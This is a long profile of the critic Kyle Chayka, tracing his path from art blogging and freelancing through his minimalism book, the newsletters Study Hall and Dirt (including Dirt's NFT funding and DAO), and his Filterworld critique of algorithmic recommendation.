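# Kyle Chayka's career, from art blogging to The New Yorker's technology column

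## Art criticism, freelance essays and the first book, 2010 to 2020

Kyle Chayka is an American journalist and critic who writes "Infinite Scroll", The New Yorker's weekly column on technology and culture. He has published two books, *The Longing for Less* (2020), on minimalism, and *Filterworld* (2024), on how recommendation software has affected culture. He began as an art critic, and readers now know him mainly for his writing on recommendation software and for examining apps, cafés and memes as a critic would a painting.

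### From the museum to the blog

Chayka first studied art history in his last year of high school, from H.W. Janson's survey textbook. He also went to a weekly after-school programme at the Aldrich Museum in Connecticut, where he learned that curators existed, he told Olunkwa (*Kyle Chayka*, 2024). He took a degree in international affairs and art history at Tufts University, near Boston, according to a magazine profile by Arrouas (*Kyle Chayka*, 2018). Contemporary art interested him most, but Tufts taught little of it, so he worked on older material. One professor taught Latin American art through postcolonial theory, and another used semiotics, the study of signs, to interpret medieval artefacts.

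Chayka interned in the contemporary department of the Museum of Fine Arts, Boston, and found it "incredibly boring". He spent most of that summer updating the card catalogue of where objects were kept. Curating was largely caretaking and logistics, and a show could take five years or more to organise. He told Olunkwa that he had liked art history because it let him interpret work for people who did not know much about it. A critic could do that more quickly and without the logistics. His models were the critics Jerry Saltz at New York magazine, Peter Schjeldahl at The New Yorker and Roberta Smith at The New York Times, and art blogs such as Art Fag City and Hyperallergic, which followed the galleries from Chelsea to Bushwick.

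Chayka graduated in 2010, after the financial crisis, and could not find a job or internship in the United States. He had studied in Beijing in 2008, and an editor he knew offered him about $1,000 a month to return and work for Leap, an art magazine there. He stayed about six months, then moved to Brooklyn when Hyperallergic offered him a job as a staff writer. "I think I got that job because I tweeted a lot," he told Olunkwa, adding that he hoped the writing had been good too.

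Hrag Vartanian and Veken Gueyikian launched Hyperallergic in 2009 as what they called a "blogazine", according to AGBU's *Partners in Criticism*. Chayka was its first staff writer, according to his publisher's biography, Penguin Random House's *Kyle Chayka*. He posted daily for nine months, on subjects including street art, Chinese contemporary art and the best art videos on YouTube. In his goodbye post, Hyperallergic's *A Fond Farewell*, he said he was proudest that the blog had helped break the news of the Chinese government's arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei. He also listed his profanely titled explainer on relational aesthetics, the theory of art made out of social encounters, and his defense of his own generation of artists against critics who found it vapid. The post mentions Ai's recent release, which dates it to the summer of 2011.

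He left for Artinfo, another art-news site, as an assistant editor and rose to associate editor. In September 2012, Hyperallergic (2012) announced that he was returning as a senior editor. The Columbia Journalism Review, however, dates his full-time freelancing from the same year, directly after the Artinfo job. Perhaps the editorship was short, or he did both at once.

The Brooklyn art world suited Chayka better than Chelsea, where he had tried and failed to get gallery internships, and where one dealer interviewed him with a Rothko propped in the next chair. In Brooklyn he went to open studios and artist-run spaces, and met artists who were starting to make work on the internet and about it. An art critic in that scene had to look at blogs and social media accounts as art, so it was a small step from reviewing shows to reviewing the internet. He explained in CJR's *Q&A* (2023) that art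 criticism has no plot, so its drama has to come from describing the thing in front of you as well as you can, and he found that this also worked for TikTok and podcasts. He told Arrouas that artists saw no barrier between cultural objects and ordinary life, which got him thinking about how one might analyse a period through its look.

### Thirteen stories a month

Chayka entered a media business that was changing quickly. Independent blogs ranged from the Gawker network to tiny outfits like Hyperallergic that were trying to support themselves. Venture capitalists, meanwhile, poured money into BuzzFeed, Vox Media and Vice in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Chayka told Olunkwa that much of these new companies' business was collecting viral clips and tweets that other people had posted, republishing them, and making money from the traffic.

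That traffic came to depend on feeds, the streams of posts that people scroll through on social media. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, and a user who scrolls back far enough will see everything from the accounts they follow. In an algorithmic feed, software ranks posts by predicting which ones the user will like, click or watch. Most social media feeds were chronological at the start of the decade, and Chayka dates the main shift towards recommendation to around 2015 and 2016. He likes to describe how it affected a menswear influencer he interviewed, who used to post a picture of his coffee in the morning for followers who were having theirs. After the change, the influencer had no idea whether they would see it that morning or at eight in the evening.

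CJR's *Survival strategies of an online freelancer* (2015) profiled Chayka when he was 26 and writing an average of thirteen stories a month. He would not disclose his income but placed it in the range of a staff writer's salary at many of the outlets he wrote for, between $35,000 and $65,000 a year. At 156 stories a year, that works out to about $225 to $415 per story. He paid $900 a month for his share of a flat with three roommates in Bushwick, and $175 for a desk in a co-working space.

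These sums were in line with what other outlets offered. Freelancers on the website Who Pays Writers reported that The New Yorker's site paid most newcomers $250 for a reported piece and that The Awl, a small independent, paid $100 to $200. Vice, valued at $2.5 billion, had paid $500 for an investigative feature of 2,000 to 4,000 words. Reporting therefore paid badly by the hour. Chayka liked features best, and he funded the time they took by writing what he called "one-thought 800-word pieces", such as a September 2014 Guardian article on why every real man carries a tote bag. He reckoned that the short pieces often paid better in the end.

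About four of the thirteen stories went to Pacific Standard, a magazine that had him under contract to write a weekly technology column throughout 2015. It had also published his "Is FOMO Driving the Bitcoin Boom?" (FOMO is the fear of missing out) in December 2013. His editor there, Nicholas Jackson, praised him to CJR for his lack of perfectionism. When Jackson had no time to make a draft as good as Chayka had imagined, Chayka let it go. The compliment is odd, since Chayka said in the same profile that he wanted to become more literary, but it reflects how little time editors had. Jackson had eighteen drafts waiting in his inbox as he spoke.

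A low-paid piece could still lead to more work if other editors saw it. In December 2014 Chayka published a story about online chat rooms on Gizmodo, a technology site in the Gawker network, and within half an hour three editors had written to ask him for pitches. Larger sites such as The Daily Beast came to him when they needed something on a trending topic. Chayka later became a critic of culture made for feeds, after several years of supplying it for a few hundred dollars a piece. If anything, his criticism benefited from this work, which taught him exactly what the incentives were.

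Chayka's biggest hit of the period was "Wow This Is Doge" (The Verge, December 2013). Doge was the favourite meme of late 2013, made up of pictures of Shiba Inu dogs with the animals' inner monologue written across them in Comic Sans. Chayka tracked down the dogs' owners, applying what an art historian would call provenance research to a picture that most people knew only as a joke. Such research traces where an image came from and whose hands it passed through. The next year he returned to the subject in the online magazine Matter with an essay on the strange persistence of a meme's fame. By then, he told CJR, he had got over the worst of his worry about money. It took him about six months of freelancing to "stop freaking out" and a year and a half to trust that he could do ambitious work and still pay the bills. In April 2014 Newsweek put his report on biometric surveillance on its cover.

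Vice's *Kyle Chayka*, an index of his writing for the company, shows how his subjects changed. In 2012 he explained how going viral had changed art. By 2015 he was writing about artists who turned their work into start-ups, and about branded virtual reality. In 2018 he wrote about Bitcoin as a luxury good, comparable to a Birkin bag. Most of these pieces still involve art, but they focus increasingly on technology and shopping.

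In March 2016 Racked, a site about shopping and fashion, published "The Last Lifestyle Magazine", Chayka's profile of Kinfolk and its co-founder Nathan Williams. Kinfolk was a magazine about simple living, with matte covers and pastel backgrounds, and its spare, pale style had spread across Instagram. Longform's *Kyle Chayka*, an archive of magazine journalism, says the article is about how Kinfolk "makes money while driving people crazy". Some of the money came from brands. Dezeen's *Kinfolk's influence on Instagram is "kind of scary" says magazine's co-founder* reports that Williams had set up a company, Ouur Media, which made campaigns, films and publications for clients including Zara, West Elm and LG Electronics.

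Where the piece appeared mattered to Chayka, who said on the Longform podcast that he wanted to write about lifestyle in a lifestyle magazine and criticise technology in a technology one, so that the article "sneaks in, and then blows up". The piece did little damage, however. Four years later Kinfolk ran *Kyle Chayka*, d'Arc Taylor's friendly interview with him about minimalism, with photographs taken at an open-air museum in Tokyo.

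### From an essay to a book

Kinfolk was also where the book began, or near it. Chayka told Slone (2020), in *'Minimalism is a Survival Strategy'*, that in 2015 and 2016 he kept hearing the word "minimalism" applied to bars, hotels and a way of life with few possessions, and that he had been looking at Kinfolk a good deal. He remembered from his studies that Minimalism was an art movement of the 1960s. The art seemed to have almost nothing to do with the bars. Out of that mismatch came "The Oppressive Gospel of Minimalism" (New York Times Magazine, 2016), an essay that Chayka describes on his website as being "on the trendy misuse of the word". The book grew from it, according to Arrouas. (In the same year he wrote "Welcome to AirSpace", an essay on why cafés around the world had come to look alike.)

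Meanwhile, he kept freelancing, and some of his articles read like research for his first book. In 2017 he profiled the Minimalists, two bloggers who advocate owning less, for The Cut. In 2019 he wrote for The New Republic about Marie Kondo's Netflix series on tidying and about an exhibition of art inspired by *The Tale of Genji*, the eleventh-century Japanese novel. He also wrote an essay for Harper's on flower arranging and existentialism in 1950s Japan. The Minimalists, Kondo and *Genji* all appear in the book, *The Longing for Less: Living with Minimalism*, which Bloomsbury published in January 2020.

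Chayka wanted to know how an avant-garde movement had turned into "the generic luxury style of the 2010s". He organised the book around four qualities he considers the essence of minimalism, rather than as a straight history. The qualities are reduction, emptiness, silence and shadow, and he moves among artists, composers, architects and writers who practised them. For silence, he discusses the composer John Cage and his *4'33"*, in which the musicians play nothing. For shadow, he turns to Japan, with Junichiro Tanizaki's *In Praise of Shadows* (1933) and court literature from around the year 1000, whose writers preferred suggestion to plain statement.

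The book mainly distinguishes between minimalism as a consumer style and minimalism as an artistic practice. The consumer style took hold after the recession of 2008. Joshua Fields Millburn and Ryan Nicodemus, the Minimalists of the 2017 profile, left six-figure corporate jobs in 2011 to tell people that they owned too much. Kondo's manual on tidying came out in English in 2014 and sold millions of copies. The advice came with a look of white walls, pale wood and a single plant. Chayka complains that this style offers shopping and tidying as an answer to problems that neither can solve. "Your bedroom might be cleaner, but the world stays bad," he writes. He observes that it is easy to feel like a minimalist when a phone can order a meal or a ride, but the phone depends on mines, undersea cables and badly paid labour that its owner never sees.

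The minimalist artists had a different aim. In New York in the 1960s, Dan Flavin showed fluorescent light tubes and Agnes Martin painted exact grids, works that neither depicted nor symbolised anything. In Chayka's account, an artwork no longer had to represent anything or express the artist. It was enough for the work to be there and for a viewer to notice what being in a room with it was like. "Sensation replaced interpretation," he writes. None of the artists liked the minimalist label, which came from a 1965 essay by the British philosopher Richard Wollheim that was not about them.

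Donald Judd, who made boxes of metal and concrete, is the best example of how the two minimalisms overlap. In a 1965 essay, Judd argued that a work did not need many parts for a viewer to compare and analyse, because the interesting thing was the whole. He called such works, which were neither painting nor sculpture, "specific objects", and had industrial fabricators make them to remove any trace of the artist's hand. He also bought a five-storey former factory at 101 Spring Street in SoHo, then a district of workshops, and lived there with a few pieces of plain furniture among his own and his friends' art. Chayka says the bedroom "inspired a thousand Dwell photo shoots", referring to the magazine about modern houses. From the 1980s onwards, fashion brands adopted the look of the SoHo loft and sold it as an authentic way to live. Chayka told Slone that, in time, every new condominium was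 a loft.

In 1973 Judd moved to Marfa, a small ranching town in the Texas desert, to get away from the SoHo lifestyle and have space to make large permanent works. The shops there had little furniture, so he commissioned what he needed from local carpenters. By 2020 the Judd Foundation was selling those designs at $2,100 for a chair and $9,000 for a desk, as Owens (2020) noted in *Minimal effort*, a review for the art magazine Apollo. Marfa by then had sleek hotels, and visitors took pictures for Instagram in front of an art installation in the form of a Prada shop. Chayka partly accepts the sceptical view that the art was always going to become a luxury good. He writes that the emptiness of Minimalist work helped it become a commodity, because "it could be whatever you wanted it to be".

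One morning in Marfa, Chayka walks out into the scrub to see *15 Untitled Works in Concrete* (1980–84), Judd's long line of huge open boxes. Their pattern becomes clear only as he walks along them. The sun is harsh, but the insides of the boxes are cool and dark. Chayka claims that an object like this can still get past the money, taste and marketing around it and return a person to plain sensation. He makes the case as an art critic would, by describing what it is like to be there, and offers no further argument to readers who don't feel it in the description.

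He draws a second contrast within architecture, between Philip Johnson's Glass House and Judd's loft. The Glass House, finished in Connecticut in 1949, has exterior walls that are all glass, and Johnson put its look above everything else. The roof leaked and condensation covered the walls. On his first night there, Johnson turned on the lamps and saw his own reflection instead of the landscape. Chayka sees the house as an example of minimalism as control, and he told Slone that Judd's loft was the opposite, a space that could let anything in. At the end of the book, he recommends a minimalism that is about "giving up control instead of imposing it". *A Minimalism of Ideas, Rather Than Things*, the review in his old publication, Hyperallergic, quotes that line with approval.

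### What the reviewers said

Most reviewers liked *The Longing for Less*. In lines from The New Yorker quoted on the bookseller City Lights' page for the book, Jia Tolentino called it "a corrective" to the minimalist canon rather than an addition to it, and praised its criticism of "thing-oriented minimalism". She thought that beneath the idea of "less" as an optimised lifestyle Chayka had found something stranger, a way of living with fewer protective barriers and a stronger sense of other people's presence. According to Macmillan's page for the book, Jennifer Szalai wrote in The New York Times that Kondo's method plainly does not "spark joy" for Chayka, whereas the Minimalist artists sharpen his senses, and that the minimalism he seeks is "a deeper engagement" with the world. Kirkus Reviews gave the book a starred review. According to Owens, bookshops shelved it in sections ranging from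 literary arts to self-help.

Owens admired the book but doubted that Chayka had been fair to Kondo. Chayka groups her with the lifestyle bloggers and finds her rigid because she tells people exactly how to fold and store what they keep. Owens replies that Kondo treats objects with reverence. She thanks each garment before discarding it, and she spent five years as an attendant at a shrine of Shinto, a religion that finds the sacred in everything. The objection is a good one, because Chayka himself praises a similar attention to what is already around you in Judd and the Japanese court writers. He seems to have missed it in Kondo because she had a brand and a Netflix series.

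The harshest review was The New Republic's *The Hollow Politics of Minimalism*. The reviewer thought Chayka had not fully answered his own question of how the art became a luxury style, and criticized the politics of both the art and the lifestyle. The Minimalists were mostly white men who believed they could work in a neutral realm with no person in it. The art historian Anna Chave had argued in 1990 that their work was full of the will to dominate. The reviewer also raised an episode that Chayka leaves out, the death of the Cuban American artist Ana Mendieta, who was married to the Minimalist sculptor Carl Andre. She fell from the couple's thirty-fourth-floor home in New York in 1985. A court acquitted Andre of her murder, but the case split the New York art world, and his detractors have argued ever since that the blankness of his art helped to shield him. The reviewer concluded that making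 blank metal objects during the upheavals of the 1960s was also a retreat, and one that required privilege.

The reviewer and Chayka both fault the minimalist lifestyle for replacing politics with self-improvement. They disagree about the art, and this disagreement is central to the book because Chayka's contrast between the art and the tidy bedroom depends on the art being an encounter with the world. If Judd's boxes were another way of shutting the world out, the two minimalisms would have more in common than Chayka allows. Judd gave the reviewer some support when he wrote in 1970 that his early work had nothing to do with "the society, the institutions and grand theories". The Marfa passage suggests Chayka would answer that the artist's motives do not decide what a visitor experiences in front of the boxes forty years later, although that answer would still leave Mendieta out of the story.

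Bloomsbury reissued the book in paperback in January 2024 with an afterword and a new subtitle, *What's Missing from Minimalism*. Chayka had told Arrouas in 2018, before he finished the minimalism book, that his next one would be about the influence of digital culture on the physical world.

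## Study Hall, Dirt and One Thing, and how they were paid for

Chayka and the journalist P.E. Moskowitz started Study Hall in Brooklyn in 2015, the year Chayka was writing thirteen stories a month. It began as a coworking space for freelance writers, according to its About page. It then became a newsletter and an email discussion list, and members paid for it through Patreon, a site that collects monthly payments from supporters. Chayka told Olunkwa he had realised that people would pay directly for an online-only publication. He wanted to make one for the freelancers he worked among.

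### What Study Hall's members bought

About 4,500 people were paying for Study Hall by August 2020, according to Nieman Lab's *Study Hall, the gossipy media site for freelancers* (2020), and it had just opened its own website. A full membership cost $11 a month and included a weekly digest of media news, a newsletter of job openings and calls for pitches, the email list, a Slack channel and an archive of articles. Cheaper tiers with less access started at $1, and media workers of colour could also join for $1. Membership income would have been between $4,500 and $49,500 a month, depending on how many people paid each price. Study Hall also sold classified ads, and editorial consulting to brands and other publications. Of its seven staff, only the managing editor, Erin Schwartz, worked full-time.

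Chayka thought the private email list had helped Study Hall grow. Members used it to compare pay rates, swap editors' addresses and complain about late payments. Comparing rates was useful because one site might pay several times what another did. Amanda Silberling, now a writer at TechCrunch, found a client through the Slack channel and earned $11,000 from that client over about five months. Her account comes from testimonials on Study Hall's site, so it is probably not typical. Study Hall's staff likened it to AARP, the American association for older people. Unlike a union, Study Hall did not negotiate contracts.

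The list also caused trouble. A writer on it accused Anna Maltby, an editor at the health publication Elemental, of stealing a pitch and assigning it to someone else. Maltby told Nieman Lab she would never do that. She called the writer, and the conversation led to a new assignment. She had heard about the accusation only because somebody broke the rule against repeating posts outside the list, which was punishable by a ban. Chayka admitted that things sometimes got out and that nobody could control it.

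In June 2023 the founders sold Study Hall to OutVoice, a company whose software pays freelancers on behalf of publishers. Scire (2023), in *OutVoice, a freelancer platform for media companies, has acquired Study Hall*, called it a "six-figure deal". Moskowitz (2023), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, told members that neither founder had been involved day to day for a while. Both worked full-time as writers and could not give Study Hall the time or money it needed. Moskowitz added that the two of them had still owned it on paper, although the 2020 Nieman Lab article had described Study Hall as worker-owned.

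The Objective's *Study Hall isn't like other media outlets. Unless?* compared the owners' lack of openness about the sale to that of the big media companies Study Hall had set itself against, and pointed out that the new owner processed payments for publishers that Study Hall might want to criticise. Juwan Holmes, a former member, thought Study Hall would have far less value if it stopped criticising the media from the workers' side. Erin Corbett, who ran the editorial side, replied that she would leave the day that happened. The new owners turned the tier for media workers of colour into a general discount that required a justification. They promised never to force a price rise on existing members, but new members later had to pay $9.99 to $19.99 a month, or half that if they qualified for the discount, which raised the lowest price from $1 to about $5.

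Chayka defended the sale on Twitter by predicting that many small subscription publications would merge. He argued that a publication lasts when it has a staff, and that readers can become as attached to an institution's voice as to a person's. Both founders kept part of the company at first. By August 2026, Chayka had written on his website that he had "exited" both Study Hall and Dirt, which presumably means he no longer has a stake in either.

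### How Dirt turned NFTs into essays

Chayka came up with the idea for Dirt during lockdown. He told Inbox Collective, a site about newsletters, that people were watching television all day and asking each other what to watch next, so a daily email on the subject seemed a good fit. He set it up on Substack, a newsletter service, and the first issue went out on 5 December 2020. He asked Daisy Alioto, a writer he had met through Study Hall, to join him as co-founder. About a year later they incorporated the business as Dirt Media, according to *The taste of Dirt*, a New York Times profile of Alioto (McAdory, 2024).

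The newsletter covered streaming shows, memes and internet habits, with essays on YouTube desk tours and on what the computer game The Sims can teach about grief. It was free to read. Nieman Lab's *Think of it as a Kickstarter tote bag but much, much better* (2021) reported that the newsletter paid writers $500 for 500 words. That was twice what The New Yorker's site paid most newcomers for a reported piece in 2015.

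Chayka had come across NFTs while profiling the digital artist Beeple for The New Yorker. An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a unique, tradable certificate attached to a digital file and recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Anyone can still copy the file, but the certificate has an owner, as a numbered print does. In 2021, when the market was booming, he decided that Dirt could use NFTs as a business model as well as cover them.

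Dirt held its first NFT sale in May 2021. Chayka's friend Mark Costello made animated pictures of Dirty, the newsletter's mascot, a cartoon pile of dirt. Dirt offered them on Mirror, a cryptocurrency publishing platform, in three editions: one copy of Rainbow Wave, 30 of Pearl Pink and 100 of Pea Green. Buyers paid in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The investor Fred Wilson bought a Pea Green for 0.05 ether and recommended the sale in *Funding Friday* (2021), a post on his blog, AVC. Axios reported that all 131 NFTs sold within a week for more than $33,000.

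Buyers got the picture, which they could resell, and access to private channels on the chat service Discord. They also received a share of 14,000 DIRT tokens, which would later count as votes. Chayka and Alioto gradually converted the ether into dollars, in case the exchange rate moved against them, and spent the money on a "season" of newsletters edited by the writer Jason Diamond, with no guarantee of a second. At $500 each, $33,000 would have paid for 66 essays, with nothing left for the editor and the artist.

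To raise money, Dirt offered 100 copies of a new picture in October at 0.1 ether each, which its sales page, *Crowdfund*, put at about $300. *Crowdfund* promised each buyer 20 more tokens and four more months of newsletters, and suggested that the NFT might later resell for more than it cost. By 19 October, 21 had sold and 0.1 ether was worth about $380. Dirt also split the proceeds of one NFT with The Fence, a small London magazine, which took 60 percent. Dirt kept 30 percent and the artist got 10.

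In *10 Lessons for Crypto Media* (2021), founders Chayka and Alioto put the first year's NFT sales at $65,000, for 244 emails. That is about $266 an email, well under the $500 fee, so they presumably wrote many issues themselves.

In January 2022, Dirt set up a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a group whose members make decisions by voting with tokens. Token holders could choose which long features Dirt would commission from a set budget. Alioto drew up the shortlist from writers Dirt had already published, so the editors were happy to run any story that won. Chayka compared the DAO to an editorial board. By the end of the year it had about 150 members.

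### The argument over NFT funding

The founders had a decent financial case. Dirt had nearly 6,000 free subscribers in October 2021, and Substack said that 5 to 10 percent of readers commonly become paying subscribers. Nieman Lab estimated from those figures that ordinary subscriptions would have brought in $15,000 to $30,000 a year, less than Dirt had raised in a week. But subscribers may renew every year, while Dirt had to make and sell something new each time the money ran out.

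They also thought subscriptions had a natural limit. Alioto argued that few people could support ten writers at $10 a month each. Chayka wanted paying readers to have more power. A New York Times subscriber who disliked the coverage could only write a letter or cancel, and he wanted readers to be able to ask for more on subjects such as books or TikTok. He did not want them to dictate what a writer said, since the point of a magazine is that someone else chooses what goes in it. Alioto thought a publication could have fans like those of streetwear, who collect limited editions and wear the brand.

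Chayka made some of the objections himself. In 2021 he told Catucci, in *My Internet*, that cryptocurrency had "a terrible effect on the environment" and had worsened inequality, but he could not shake the belief that it was part of the future. In the year-end review he called buying NFTs on Ethereum "something of a joke", because the network's fees ran from $60 to several hundred dollars for even a minor transaction. He also found it almost impossible to reach buyers. The founders could see that the average collector held $570 in Dirt NFTs and 78 NFTs in all, but they often had no names or email addresses for the collectors.

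This last problem seems to me the most serious, because it suggests that many of the customers were more interested in collecting NFTs than in reading the newsletter. The buyers included Silicon Valley investors and other DAOs, and part of the appeal for NFT enthusiasts was that a respectable newsletter might improve the technology's reputation. Dirt also planned to cover more NFT projects in its second season, which was awkward because it relied on selling NFTs for income.

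Others doubted that readers wanted a vote at all. Maria Bustillos ran the publication Popula and had lived through the failure of Civil, an earlier attempt to fund journalism with a blockchain. She told the Columbia Journalism Review that people have other things to do, such as making dinner (*The Cryptoptimists*, 2022).

The newsletter Today in Tabs called the NFTs "little more than digital tchotchkes" and advised anyone new to the idea not to buy. Its author, a friend of Chayka's, was more interested in the DAO. In 1999 he had started Kuro5hin, a group blog where members voted on what to publish, and people had wrecked the voting by opening fake accounts. He thought tokens might prevent this because, unlike email addresses, they are scarce and cost money. He did not discuss the drawback that someone with more money can buy more votes.

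### After the crash

In May 2022 Dirt raised $1.2 million from investors, led by the crypto fund Collab+Currency. Dirt (2022) announced at the same time that NFTs had brought in about $90,000 from 187 crypto wallets, and that all of it had gone to contributors. Axios' *Dirt raises $1.2 million seed round amid web3 push* (2022) put the sales at over $100,000. The investment was about thirteen times Dirt's own figure for the NFTs. A year earlier Chayka had called the first sale "a proof of concept that NFTs alone could fund a small media company", but while NFTs had paid for a run of short essays, a company with staff needed investors.

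Weeks later the crypto market collapsed, and by July ether had lost more than three-quarters of its peak value. Dirt had its investment by then, and in August it hired its first staff writer, Terry Nguyen from Vox. Chayka stepped back from daily work in 2022 to concentrate on his second book and The New Yorker. He still had a stake in August 2024, so he must have left fully sometime in the next two years.

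As chief executive, Alioto gradually moved Dirt away from crypto. In February 2023 Dirt still advertised itself on Product Hunt's *Dirt* (2023) as "The Condé Nast of Web3", web3 being a catch-all name for services built on blockchains. That year it left Substack for its own website and began selling subscriptions, but readers could pay only in ether. The editor-in-chief of Vulture, New York magazine's culture site, could not work out how to pay and had to ask Alioto for help. By the summer of 2024 Dirt accepted credit cards and charged $60 for a subscription, and Alioto was telling McAdory that she wanted to build "the Condé Nast of newsletters".

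Alioto said Dirt had between 30,000 and 40,000 subscribers. Most presumably didn't pay, because 30,000 people at $60 would have brought in $1.8 million. In January 2025 she told the podcast Creator Spotlight that she had to find $10,000 to $15,000 a month to keep Dirt going, with no office or full-time employees. The host thought Dirt paid about 50 cents a word, half the 2021 rate. Alioto has said on the Longform podcast that every piece she writes herself saves the company money.

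The streetwear idea lasted better than the NFTs. Dirt sold hats, bracelets and perfume, often in limited runs. It also bought a design newsletter, which it renamed Prune, and started one about books in 2025. In 2026 it launched Dirt Books, an imprint that plans at least two titles a year, according to Publishers Weekly. The first titles were Lauren Napier's memoir of the Warped Tour music scene, due in June, and *Total Depravity*, Geoffrey Mak's novel about Berlin raves, due in November. Alioto wanted to publish books that grew out of Dirt without first having to sell them to an editor elsewhere.

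### One Thing

Chayka's current newsletter, One Thing, is a Substack weekly about quality in culture that he writes with collaborators. It has no tokens or votes. One issue, *The revenge of elitism*, paired an essay of his with Emily Chang's reviews of burgers and the redesigned MoMA design store. In 2026 he asked in *Should you write a Substack instead of a book?* whether writers should start a paid newsletter rather than write a book, since people now pay more for newsletters. He is keeping both options open himself, with a third book coming from Doubleday.

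Chayka told CJR in 2023 that the internet had "passed 'peak platform'". He thought people were tiring of the big public networks and wanted smaller, more private spaces and a more direct connection to the people whose work they liked. He named Substack, Patreon and Discord as places that offered this. In the 2021 interview with Catucci, he advised readers to pay for the things they want to read and then mostly read those.

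Study Hall is his best evidence, since thousands of people paid for it every month, though the founders still didn't have enough money to develop it as they wanted. When he spoke to Olunkwa in 2024, he was more cautious about how fast things would change. He thought Facebook and TikTok were so large that a new platform would struggle to get attention, and that any alternative would have to start with small groups enjoying themselves online until others wanted to join. He also doubted that every writer wanted to be a public personality, or should have to be. He said the most powerful media companies were now the most traditional ones, including The New Yorker.

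## From "AirSpace" to "Filterworld", the argument that algorithms flatten culture

Chayka's criticism of the big platforms began with the decor of coffee shops. In the mid-2010s, when he was travelling as a freelance magazine writer, he would arrive at his Airbnb in a new city, open Yelp or Google Maps and search for "hipster coffee shop". In *How social media algorithms 'flatten' our culture by making decisions for us* (2024), he told the radio programme Fresh Air that he found much the same café in Tokyo, Los Angeles, Copenhagen and Berlin, with white subway tiles, reclaimed wood, latte art and a fiddle leaf fig. Starbucks branches look alike because head office wants them to, but these cafés had independent owners and nobody had told them to match. Chayka worked on the question for the next eight years, and an essay about cafés grew into a book about culture in general.

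### Places, then taste, then nerves

Chayka named the style in "Welcome to AirSpace" (The Verge, August 2016). He called AirSpace a "strange geography created by technology", as quoted in ArtsJournal's *When all the culture around us starts to look the same* (2016). It included coffee shops, bars, start-up offices, and shared living and working spaces. He relied largely on the observations of well-travelled people. Igor Schwarzmann, a Berlin consultant who found cafés through the app Foursquare, told him they all looked the same and blamed "a harmonisation of tastes", according to TRT World's *Airbnb leads us towards dull uniformity*. Laurel Schwulst, a New York designer, had been browsing Airbnb listings around the world since 2011 and saving the interiors she liked, according to Longreads.

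Chayka also borrowed the term "non-places" from the anthropologist Marc Augé, who applied it to hotels and airports in 1992. Chayka wrote that their blankness had spread to the rest of life, a line excerpted in Archinect's *Minimalist furniture. Craft beer and avocado toast. Reclaimed wood. Industrial lighting. Cortados*. He acknowledged that a visitor would probably enjoy the rooms themselves, but he feared a "nightmare version" in which a traveller could go from Madrid to Copenhagen to Beijing and sit in the same white loft each time.

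"Style Is an Algorithm" (Racked, 2018) extended Chayka's argument from interiors to judgements of taste. He tried out the Amazon Echo Look, a small camera that photographed its owner's outfit and graded it, using software and some human help. It gave high marks to popped collars, which he thought had last been fashionable when he was in middle school, and low marks to his all-grey outfits. It could tell him that he was 75 percent stylish but not why, a complaint that WBUR (2018) highlighted when he appeared on its programme On Point. He contrasted its scores with Montesquieu's account of taste, written in 1759, in which natural taste applies rules "which we do not even know", as quoted in ArtsJournal's *You Know What Taste Is?*. The comparison also weakens his complaint, since Montesquieu's person of taste could not have given reasons either. Chayka's better point was that a machine judging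 clothes by what people already like will reward more of the same, in a feedback loop where "nothing original emerges", as Low (2018) quoted him in *Have Algorithms Destroyed Personal Taste?*.

"The Age of Algorithmic Anxiety", published in The New Yorker in July 2022, describes how algorithmic recommendations make people feel. It opens with Valerie Peter, a 23-year-old student in Manchester who had always thought leg warmers "ugly, hideous, ridiculous", but bought a pair after TikTok, Instagram and Pinterest kept showing them to her. She wrote to a fashion critic that she no longer knew whether her tastes were her own or came from an algorithm. Chayka called this algorithmic anxiety, the unease of being judged by recommendation software that people can't see or control.

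Chayka credits the phrase to Shagun Jhaver, a scholar of social computing who interviewed fifteen Airbnb hosts in 2018 in collaboration with the company. Most of them worried about where their listings appeared in search results, and one complained that worse flats ranked higher. Chayka also surveyed his online friends and followers. More than a hundred replied, and all but five said that algorithmic feeds had taken up more of their time online over the years. The respondents were not a neutral sample, because they already knew or followed a technology critic and chose to answer his questions about algorithms.

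In the essay, the scholar Patricia de Vries told Chayka that algorithmic anxiety is no more about algorithms than the fear of heights is about heights. Taina Bucher, another scholar, called the algorithm "a proxy for technology, and people's relationships to the machine". Chayka accepted that people who blame "the algorithm" may be lumping together recommendation software, surveillance, monopoly and an advertising business model, a caution that applies to everything he has written on the subject.

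Doubleday published Chayka's *Filterworld* on 16 January 2024 (Penguin Random House, 2024). The title is his name for a culture in which algorithmic recommendation governs most of what people see and make. He uses "flatness" to mean both sameness and "a reduction into simplicity", in which the least ambiguous and least disruptive work gets the most promotion (quoted in The Spectator's *Have we all become slaves to algorithms*). The book extends the idea to music, television, publishing, food and tourism.

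### From the feed to the café

The causal argument has four steps. Platforms rank posts by how likely each user is to engage with them. Creators learn what the ranking rewards and copy it, and their work comes to look alike. Some of these steps have much better support than others.

Nobody seriously disputes that platforms rank what they show users. In On the Media's *Micah Speaks To Kyle Chayka About The Filter World*, Chayka explained the ranking through Ringo, a music recommender that the MIT Media Lab built in the mid-1990s. Users listed bands they liked, and Ringo found people with similar lists and suggested to each what the others enjoyed. Today's platforms do this at a far larger scale, using clicks, shares and viewing time instead of lists. The software can count attention but has no measure of quality, so it cannot determine whether Bach is better than Mozart. Chayka also insists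 that people set its goals. He compares it to the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "machine" with a man hidden inside, because it too is "a series of human decisions" passed off as technology, as quoted in Los Angeles Review of Books' *Drowning in Mediocre Data*.

It is less clear whether makers learn what the ranking rewards, because the companies keep their formulas secret. The Airbnb hosts Jhaver studied repainted walls, replaced furniture and took more flattering photographs. Some falsely marked their listings "child safe" in the hope of ranking higher, though Airbnb could not confirm that this had any effect. The hosts were relying on "folk theories". Still, hosts who share a mistaken theory may all paint their walls white, so the sameness Chayka describes could arise even if nobody understands the algorithm. He also interviewed café owners in Bucharest and Berlin who had designed for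 Instagram and then saw their engagement fall when the platform changed, according to *The Age of Cultural Stagnation*, The New Republic's review of the book.

Chayka's example of a menswear influencer, whose morning coffee post might reach his followers in the evening, supports the argument that algorithms flatten culture less well than Chayka suggests. In the story as Chayka told it to Olunkwa, the influencer loses control over when people see his posts, and with it a moment shared with strangers, but he does not start copying anyone. The example would show flattening only if he and many other influencers gave up morning coffees for pictures that work at any hour.

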